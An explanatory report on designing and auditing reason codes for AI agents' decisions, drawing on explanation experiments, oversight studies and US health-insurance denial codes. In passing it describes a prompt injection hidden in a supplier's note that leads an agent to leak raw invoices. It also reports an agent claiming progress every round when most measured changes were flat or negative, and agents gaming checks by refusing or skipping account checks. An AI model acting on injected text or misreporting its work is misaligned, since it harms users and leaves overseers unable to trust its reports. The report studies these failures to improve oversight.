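Campaigners have based complaints on the statements themselves. GFF (2025), a German civil liberties organisation, filed a complaint against Facebook under Articles 17 and 24. In both this complaint and one against TikTok, GFF argues that a statement must contain enough detail for users to assess and use their legal remedies. The database could strengthen such complaints by showing how many other people received the same paragraph.

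## What people do with short reasons: experiments and insurance appeals

In its complaints, GFF assumes that people who get a clear reason can use it to contest a decision. Experiments and records of appeals give some idea of how often people do so. Researchers have tested one-line reasons, plans, summaries and full logs on readers, but apparently not labels from a fixed list, so the evidence about reason codes is indirect.

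### An empty reason at the photocopier

For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), researchers approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the researcher had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

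| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond automatically to anything in the form of a reason when little is at stake, and think about its content when agreeing would take effort. If that applies to reason codes, a manager approving dozens of $20 refunds might accept any label.

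There are too few data to conclude much, since each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. The statistician Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50% across both sizes of favour, and that the standard error of this increase is about 11 percentage points. That increase could easily be due to chance.

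Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication that used different wording, did not reproduce the result in studies of 42 and 96 people. In another of Folkes's studies, people were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt sick, so they had evidently listened to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one popular books have taken from the experiment.

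### Empty reasons in software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations, ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten learned what the app calculated from the details and how certain it was of each recommendation.

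Two of the ten people who got no explanation said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. For lunch, the app recommended a salad, the food the mother liked least. Nobody who got no explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

Choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake, because the mother would accept one if avoiding it hurt her diet too much. But the empty explanations gave no information about how much better the salad was. Five people who got real explanations used that information and decided the salad's advantage was too small to override her taste. The groups were tiny, so a larger study might not find the same pattern.

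Poor explanations can also reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Odd explanations probably reduce trust more than empty ones because they give readers something to object to. If so, a company could win more trust with a vague code than with a precise one that reveals a strange decision.

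The best evidence in favour of short reasons comes from chess. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had online workers solve practice puzzles with a program that corrected their mistakes, then solve test puzzles without help. Some saw only the recommended move. Others also got an empty explanation ("This move is the most advantageous") or a useful one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). All the puzzles used one of two tactics, the fork or the pin, so the useful explanations resembled a set of two reason codes.

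| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

A higher score means fewer moves and less time. In the test, people who had received useful explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones, but not significantly better than those who had received none. So one line was enough to teach something, as long as it named the tactic. The researchers discarded incomplete or careless attempts, leaving 208 of 371 test attempts, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

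The three groups were about equally satisfied, and those given useful explanations rated them no more informative than those given empty ones did. A company that surveys readers about its reason codes could therefore get good ratings for useless codes. For the same reason, the favourable ratings for Vineis and colleagues' trace-based explanations may not mean that those explanations are useful.

### Plans that look reasonable

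An agent can show its plan before it acts, which gives a supervisor more to check than a label does. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent's plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three, and participants had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

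Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of participants correctly trusted the sound plans, but only 3% to 27% correctly distrusted the flawed ones. One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step, and the agent carried out only one of them. A tutorial had warned participants about this kind of fault, but the task still succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time when they could edit the plan, and it always failed when they could not.

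Editing also damaged plans that had been sound. Checking each action as the agent carried it out helped more on one task, a trip to Japan, for which the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent succeeded 3% to 6% of the time on its own and 22% to 23% of the time when people checked its actions. But supervision was mentally demanding, and people with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded.

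He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. Newer agents make fewer simple mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The 73 experienced users in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) thought the more severe failures were harder to notice, though this was their opinion and not a test result. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 people ran into at least one operational error, and many who used OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, didn't notice its errors.

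Even people who know the technology miss many of an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, an agent calculated how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

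The second study compared different summaries of an agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the checklist took longer to use. People who missed an error often said the process had looked reasonable. The same twelve people used every type of summary, but each type came with its own tasks, so the comparison is rough.

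The third study linked the checklist to the full trace. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy hardly changed (77% against 73%). Participants who missed an error were more confident in their wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The checklist's ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A reason code the agent selects could mislead a supervisor in the same way.

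Omissions seem especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people spotted errors in a model's written reasoning. They missed the error and still relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of trials where the reasoning left something out, compared with 14.5% where it contradicted itself. The code REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT is true but has the same kind of omission, because it doesn't mention the fraud flag.

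A good outcome also makes bad reasoning harder to detect. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), 195 online participants graded solutions least accurately when flawed reasoning had led to a correct answer. If the lamp did arrive broken, a reviewer may be less likely to ask why the agent ignored the flag.

### A short description, a full log or organised evidence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a manager's job. Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions that an agent proposed, half of which would break the user's instructions.

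In one example, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

Each participant used one of four displays:

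| What the participant saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, the user's instructions and the full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

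The short description is the closest of these displays to a bare reason code, and people who saw it approved more than half of the unsafe actions. The organised display quoted the user's restriction and summarised the action's effects. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rules. Participants could open the log entries behind the summary.

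This result supports short explanations that come with evidence, but their advantage over the full log may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the organised display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display.

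Most of the improvement came simply from giving people more information. The organised display added about 17 seconds to each decision, which would come to more than two hours a day for a shop with 500 refunds a day. The shop would probably also see smaller benefits than the experiment did, because half of the proposed actions in the experiment were unsafe, and people who rarely see a bad request tend to stop looking for one.

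### Codes on US health insurance claims

In all these experiments, researchers asked participants to judge a decision, but patients whose insurer refuses to pay have to decide for themselves whether to look into the refusal. US health insurers have used standard codes for refusals for more than twenty years, so patients' appeals show what people do with coded reasons when their own money is involved.

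When an insurer pays less than a doctor or hospital billed, it attaches a claim adjustment reason code to explain the difference. These are four of them:

| Code | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 16 | The claim lacks information or contains a billing error. |
| 50 | The insurer doesn't consider the service medically necessary. |
| 96 | The plan doesn't cover this charge. |
| 197 | Nobody got the required approval in advance. |

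Codes 16 and 96 are so broad that the insurer must add a second code, called a remark code, with more detail. Two letters in front of the number show who is responsible for the unpaid amount. "PR" means the patient owes it. "CO" usually means the doctor or hospital has to absorb it under its contract with the insurer. Depending on these letters, a patient can owe thousands of dollars or nothing for the same reason.

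The codes are mainly for billing staff. Federal rules entitle most privately insured patients to a notice that gives the reason for a refusal, the code and its meaning, and instructions for appealing. Code 50 identifies the point in dispute, but a patient also needs to know which medical criterion the insurer applied and what evidence would satisfy it.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses claim refusals by insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own cover. In 2023, these insurers refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. The most common reason was "other", at 34% of refusals, while a lack of medical necessity accounted for 6%. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of refusals, and insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals.

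The 34% comes from broad categories that insurers use when they report to the federal government, so a patient whose refusal was counted as "other" may still have received a precise code. Some of the vagueness comes from the reporting form, as it does in the EU's content moderation database.

Patients probably appeal when they think they have a good case, so insurers might reverse far less than 44% of the refusals that nobody challenged. Still, if even a small share of those refusals were wrong, many patients would have lost out.

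### Why so few patients appeal

Unclear codes are only one possible explanation for the low appeal rate. Many refusals cost the patient nothing. If a hospital leaves a field blank and the claim comes back with code 16, the hospital can correct the form and resend it, which doesn't count as a patient's appeal. Other refusals are correct, or involve too little money to be worth the trouble. Some patients are too ill to deal with paperwork, and many don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, most insured adults didn't know they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

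Appeals in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people, give some idea of how much these other factors matter. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient has it. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals.

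That appeal rate is at least twelve times the marketplace rate, and clearer wording is unlikely to be the main reason. A patient who can't get an operation has more at stake than one disputing a bill, and usually has a doctor who wants the operation to go ahead and can handle the appeal. The two groups also differ in age and health, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one factor. But it suggests that a clearer code would make little difference to someone with no help and not much to gain.

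But even 12% is low when most appeals succeed. To find out how much the wording matters, an insurer could randomly send some patients a more specific reason and compare how often each group appeals. This would give much better evidence than asking patients which letter they prefer.

### Specific reasons for refused treatment

A federal rule is now changing the reasons insurers give, though not in a randomised way. Since 1 January 2026, the insurers it covers have had to give a specific reason whenever they refuse prior authorisation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, issued the rule in 2024. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (public insurance for people on low incomes and for children), and plans on the federal marketplace. It doesn't cover most employers' plans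 or requests for prescription drugs.

A specific reason could cite the clause or medical criterion behind the refusal, or explain how the patient's records did not meet it. "Not medically necessary" alone would probably not be enough. The insurer must give the reason to the doctor or hospital that made the request, which should make it more useful than a code sent only to the patient. A doctor who learns that the insurer wanted proof of six weeks of physiotherapy can send the records or explain why physiotherapy was unsuitable.

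The rule also requires insurers to publish yearly figures on prior authorisation, and the first were due by 31 March 2026. These cover decisions made in 2025, before insurers had to give specific reasons, so they can serve only as a baseline. Insurers must report how many requests they approved, refused, or approved after an appeal, and how long decisions took, but they do not have to report the reasons they gave.

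For most of the insurers it covers, the rule also introduced deadlines in January 2026 of seven days for standard requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. Faster decisions could change the number of refusals and appeals even if the reasons were no clearer. The 2026 figures could therefore show more successful appeals, but readers couldn't tell from them whether better reasons were the cause.

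## Building and checking a code set: a refund agent worked through

A company that designs its own reason codes can plan how to check them before its agent pays anyone. The code set below is a made-up example for the online shop whose agent refunded $180 for a damaged lamp and recorded only REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT.

### Four fields instead of one label

FINOS recommends logging what triggered an agent's decision, the data it used, the rules it considered and the risks. The shop can turn these into four fields, each with its own short list:

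| Started by | Permitted by | Deciding evidence | Contrary evidence seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_REQUEST | WITHIN_LIMIT | DAMAGE_PHOTO | FRAUD_FLAG |
| STAFF_REQUEST | STAFF_APPROVAL | CARRIER_REPORT | EARLIER_REFUND |
| CARRIER_NOTICE | LEGAL_RIGHT | RETURN_RECEIVED | LATE_REQUEST |
| BILLING_CHECK | PRODUCT_RECALL | DOUBLE_CHARGE | RECORDS_CONFLICT |
| NONE_RECORDED | NONE_RECORDED | CUSTOMER_STATEMENT | CHECKED_CLEAR |
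| NOT_COVERED | NOT_COVERED | NONE_RECORDED | NONE_RECORDED |
| | | NOT_COVERED | NOT_COVERED |

The lamp refund now gets this record:

| Field | Value | Where to look in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Started by | CUSTOMER_REQUEST | Event 1, the customer's message |
| Permitted by | WITHIN_LIMIT | Events 2, 3 and 6: the order, the policy and the payment |
| Deciding evidence | CUSTOMER_STATEMENT | Event 1 |
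| Contrary evidence seen | FRAUD_FLAG | Event 4, the customer's account |

A manager can see from this that the agent refunded a customer who had an active fraud flag, based only on the customer's word. The code REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT left out both facts. The refund may still have been right, but the manager now knows to ask whether it was.

In the contrary-evidence field, CHECKED_CLEAR means the agent made all the required checks and found nothing against the refund. NONE_RECORDED means some of those checks are missing from the trace and the others found nothing, so the agent may have missed a warning. NOT_COVERED means the agent found a warning that has no code in the list. If the shop merged these values, an agent that never opened the account would look as careful as one that did.

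The name "deciding evidence" is slightly too strong, because only rerunning the agent could show that the customer's statement decided the refund. Without reruns, the shop should read the field as the evidence on file that met the policy's requirements.

Separate fields keep the lists short. The table has only 26 entries, but a single list would need 6 × 6 × 7 × 7 = 1,764 codes to make the same distinctions, even with one value per field. Some refunds need two values in one field, such as a late request from a flagged account. The shop should record both, because a rule for choosing between them would hide one. The drawbacks are that readers have at least four labels to take in for each refund, and that the code counts in a field can add up to more than the number of refunds.

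### One code as a test on the trace

People can disagree about what a written definition means, so the shop should also write each code as a test that software can run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a language for such tests. A rule in this language can require certain tool calls to appear in the trace, and can specify their order, inputs or number. Each rule gives a yes or no without needing a language model to judge the result.

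This is the test for WITHIN_LIMIT, with an invented policy version:

| Part of the test | Requirement | Lamp refund |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The agent read the order and the policy, and a refund call succeeded. | Events 2, 3 and 6 |
| Order | Both readings came before the refund call. | 2 and 3 come before 6 |
| Policy version | The agent read the version in force that day. | Version 7 |
| Amount | This refund plus any earlier ones on the order is within the limit. | $180 + $0 ≤ $200 |
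| Pointers | The record links to each event above. | 2, 3, 6 |

The amount rule adds earlier refunds so that an agent can't pay $300 as two refunds of $150 and get WITHIN_LIMIT for both.

The test for FRAUD_FLAG is shorter. For a refund call r:

FRAUD_FLAG applies if a tool returned an active flag for r's customer before r

The test checks only what the tool returned in event 4, so it doesn't matter that the agent's plan in event 5 omits the flag. "Seen" therefore means only that the agent received the warning, not that it took the warning into account.

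The order of events matters because a shop that checked only whether the right events were present would miss an agent that pays before it reads the policy. When Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models multi-step arithmetic tasks with a set procedure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls.

Tests can also be too easy to pass. In another experiment, Elkoussy and Perez checked whether every file path, number and identifier in an answer had appeared in a tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes automatically. When they told models to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but most of the extra passes were refusals. CHECKED_CLEAR would have the same weakness if it meant only that no warning appears in the trace. Its test must require that the agent opened the account, the order history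 and the delivery record.

Some values have to be judged by a person or a model. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) says that this kind of test cannot decide rules about the meaning of free text. Such a test can confirm that the customer sent a photo before the refund, but not that the photo shows a broken lamp. The record should therefore name the person or model that judged the photo.

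A code should describe something that has already happened. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues studied US doctors who overrode a computer's warning that two drugs might interact. The doctors had to choose a reason from a short list, and they most often chose "will monitor as recommended". The researchers then checked whether the doctors had ordered the relevant test in time, for example within three days for the drug methotrexate. They had done so in only 43 of 121 overrides that were otherwise reasonable. The study picked the doctors who overrode warnings most often, so the typical rate may be better. A refund code such as FLAG_WILL_REVIEW would have the same problem, because the agent would record it at the time of payment, before any review had happened.

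This approach mainly requires expert time, since someone who knows the refund policy has to write every test, and a mistake in a test produces the same wrong code each time. The work is easier if the trace and the policy use the same names for things, as Meng and colleagues propose. They tried this with research agents in three projects and saw no sign that it made the agents less effective. The tests need only a log of inputs, tool calls and results. FINOS places such a log in the second-lowest of its four levels of record-keeping, below the level at which a company pays for the agent to write out its reasoning before each tool call.

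Passing a test doesn't make the policy sensible. If $200 is too generous a limit, WITHIN_LIMIT will still be correct every time.

### How fine the codes should be

The shop could start by reading its own traces. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends reading about 100 from start to finish and grouping the failures into five to ten categories, instead of borrowing a published list. The method is for programming agents, and Jarmak says nobody has tested whether 100 is the right number. Jarmak adds that if two reviewers keep sorting the same cases differently, the traces may lack the facts needed to categorize them.

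The right level of detail depends on the reader. *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimino, 1998) gives the example of a general practitioner who would resist choosing a very specific diagnosis, and a hormone specialist who would accept nothing less specific than "insulin-dependent type II diabetes mellitus". Cimino recommends keeping several levels, with each specific code belonging to a broader one. The shop could split DAMAGE_PHOTO into broken, scratched and missing parts, and show the manager only the total.

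Fine codes are easy to merge later by adding up their counts, but splitting a broad code means going back to the old traces. This favours fine codes where software can assign them. Where people or models have to choose the code, each extra one needs a definition and examples, and gives them another chance to disagree.

### Wording for each reader

One code can have several wordings. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* explains how this works in SNOMED CT, a large code set for medical records, where each code has a single meaning but may have several terms, which vary by language and dialect. For the lamp refund, FRAUD_FLAG could appear like this:

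| Reader | Wording |
|---|---|
| Manager | The agent paid although this customer's account had an active fraud warning. |
| Auditor | The account record at event 4 had an active flag. The refund call followed at event 6, under policy version 7. |
| Customer | Not shown. The message gives the amount and the item. |

Someone has to check every wording against the definition whenever either changes, or the manager and the auditor will get different reasons for the same refund. Hiding the flag from the customer protects the shop's fraud checks, but a customer flagged by mistake then can't get the flag corrected, which matters mostly when the shop refuses the refund.

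### A limit on the catch-all code

Cimino advises against catch-all codes because their meaning depends on the rest of the list. If the shop later adds a code for wrong items, NOT_COVERED will no longer include those cases, though its name will stay the same. SNOMED CT bans codes with the phrase "not elsewhere classified" for this reason.

A small shop can't expect its list to be complete, and without NOT_COVERED the agent would have to choose the nearest wrong code, which US lenders aren't allowed to do. The shop should therefore keep the code but limit its use. For example, if NOT_COVERED exceeds 5% of a month's refunds in any field, the manager could read a sample and decide whether to add a code. The 5% limit is arbitrary. A lower one would mean constantly adding codes, and a higher one would let more unexplained refunds build up.

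Asking for a comment beside the catch-all code often fails to produce a useful explanation. The doctors in Slight and colleagues' study chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides and left the explanation blank in 80 of them, though reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of those 80. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, found that 68% of the free-text reasons for overriding warnings were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh". The most common listed reason was "physician approved override", which gives almost no information beyond the fact of the override. An agent would write proper sentences, which would make an empty explanation harder to spot.

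### Versions, and who may change the list

Each record needs two version numbers, one for the refund policy and one for the code set. If the shop raises its limit to $250, WITHIN_LIMIT keeps its meaning because the test uses the limit from the policy version listed in the record.

When a code's meaning changes, the shop needs a new code, even if the old name still seems to fit. Cimino's example is "non-A-non-B hepatitis", an old diagnosis that can't simply be renamed "hepatitis C" because a patient who received it in 1980 may have had something else. The shop would face the same problem if its fraud team began to flag customers who return a lot of goods. FRAUD_FLAG would then cover both suspected fraud and frequent returns, so the shop should retire it and create a new code for each. According to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, retired SNOMED CT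 codes usually carry a stated reason, such as "outdated".

Each change to the code set means that statistics from before and after it can't be compared directly. The shop can fix this by running the new tests on old traces, but only if it has kept them, which takes storage and means holding customers' data for longer.

The manager responsible for refunds could own the list, with the fraud team and an auditor each able to block a change. Before any change, an engineer should run the old and new tests on last month's traces and report how many codes would differ. The agent should not be able to add codes. This process is slow, so a new kind of refund may be coded NOT_COVERED for weeks, but it prevents someone from improving the monthly figures by quietly editing a definition.

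### How much information a code carries

Suppose the shop had kept a single list of twelve codes. The average information in a code, measured in bits, is:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of refunds with each code. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the shop uses all twelve codes equally often, H = log₂(12) = 3.58 bits. Three such questions can separate eight codes and four can separate sixteen, so twelve codes fall in between.

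Now suppose that REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT takes 70% of refunds, and the other eleven codes share the remaining 30% equally, at about 2.7% each:

H = 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 5.20 = 1.92 bits

The list still has twelve codes, but on average a code now carries only about as much information as one from a list of four equally common codes. REFUND_WITHIN_LIMIT applies in 70% of cases, so a reader could usually guess the code and learns little from seeing it.

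The calculation also shows that more detail would help most in the dominant code. Splitting it into two equally common codes would add 0.70 bits, while splitting one of the rare codes the same way would add only 0.03.

Bits measure variety, not accuracy or importance. An agent that picked its codes at random would score the full 3.58. A lopsided list may be correct if 70% of refunds really have the same reason. And if 1% of refunds had FRAUD_FLAG and the rest had CHECKED_CLEAR, the contrary-evidence field would average only 0.08 bits, although it contains the warning that the fraud team most needs. The shop can use the figure to decide which codes to look at, but shouldn't try to maximize it.

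### An audit of 300 refunds

Software can rerun the tests on every refund, but it will repeat any mistake in the tests, so the shop also needs people to recode a sample. Suppose the shop makes 10,000 refunds a month. Two people each read the traces of the same 300 randomly chosen refunds and fill in all four fields without seeing the stored codes or each other's answers. A third person settles any differences, but the shop keeps the original answers to measure agreement with Cohen's kappa. If agreement is poor, the shop should fix the definitions before it trusts any error rate.

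A stored record counts as wrong if any of its fields differs from the settled answer. Twelve wrong records out of 300 give an error rate of 4%. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different rate, so the shop should also report a range. Wilson's method, a standard formula for percentages, gives a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. If the shop repeated the audit many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. For 10,000 refunds, this range means roughly 230 to 690 wrong records.

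An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If 1% of all records were wrong, a random 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The shop can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate of wrong records is below about 1%, which could still mean up to 100 a month.

At five minutes a trace, two people who each review the same 300 refunds need 50 hours in total. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many refunds, or 200 hours. Any extra time would probably be better spent on the refunds where a wrong code matters most.

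Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 refunds went to customers with active fraud flags. A random sample of 300 would contain about three of them. With one wrong code among the three, the estimated error rate for flagged refunds would be 33%, and with none it would be zero, so the estimate would be unreliable. Jarmak recommends separate samples for rare and costly cases. Here the shop can check all 100. It should find them in the fraud team's records, because a search for FRAUD_FLAG would miss every refund that should have had the code but didn't.

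To get an overall rate, the shop has to weight each group by its size. If 20 of the 100 flagged refunds have wrong codes and the rate for the other 9,900 is 3%:

(100 × 20% + 9,900 × 3%) ÷ 10,000 = 3.17%

The overall figure looks fine, so the shop should report the 20% beside it.

Comparing flagged refunds with the fraud team's records can also reveal flags missing from the log. The recoders check the codes against the trace, so if the log had lost event 4, both would miss the flag, but the fraud team's records would still contain it.

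### When a code becomes a target

Suppose the shop pays its manager a bonus for reducing the number of refunds coded FRAUD_FLAG, or trains the agent to reduce that number. It will fall if the agent stops paying flagged customers, but also if the agent stops opening customers' accounts, because the same refunds will then get the code NONE_RECORDED.

US health insurance is a large, documented example. The government pays the private insurers in Medicare Advantage more for sicker members, and judges how sick they are partly from the diagnosis codes that insurers submit. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, reports that these insurers tend to record more diagnosis codes for their members, which raises their payments. It estimates that the government will spend 14% ($76 billion) more on these members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Only part of this comes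 from coding, because people who cost less than their diagnoses predict also tend to join the private plans. Health Capital Consultants' *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Under the Microscope* reports that MedPAC attributes about $22 billion to coding alone.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, argues that MedPAC overstates the difference in coding and ignores basic differences between the programmes. The extra codes may be accurate, since an insurer paid by diagnosis has good reason to record real conditions that others would leave out. But even accurate codes make it harder to compare how ill the two groups are.

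One remedy is to count only codes backed by evidence. From 2027, under CMS's *CY 2027 Rate Announcement*, diagnoses from "unlinked" reviews of patients' charts will no longer affect payments, except for people who switch insurers. TechTarget explains that this excludes diagnoses that aren't associated with a service. The shop can likewise ignore any code whose pointers don't lead to suitable events in the trace. This catches invented codes, but to catch an agent that avoids looking for warnings, the shop also has to watch NONE_RECORDED as closely as FRAUD_FLAG.

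The person or agent being judged shouldn't assign the codes. Jarmak describes an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent reported on its own progress over 54 rounds of work. The agent claimed an improvement every round, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative.

Training on trace tests can still work if the reward also includes other measures. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model this way. Half of the reward depended on compliance with the procedure, a quarter on the correct answer, and a quarter on how closely the model's calls matched a reference solution. Its average compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. The shop's equivalent of a correct answer is a result that doesn't depend on the codes, such as the amount it loses to fraud. If FRAUD_FLAG refunds halve while those losses stay the same, the shop should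 look for missing account checks before it pays the bonus.
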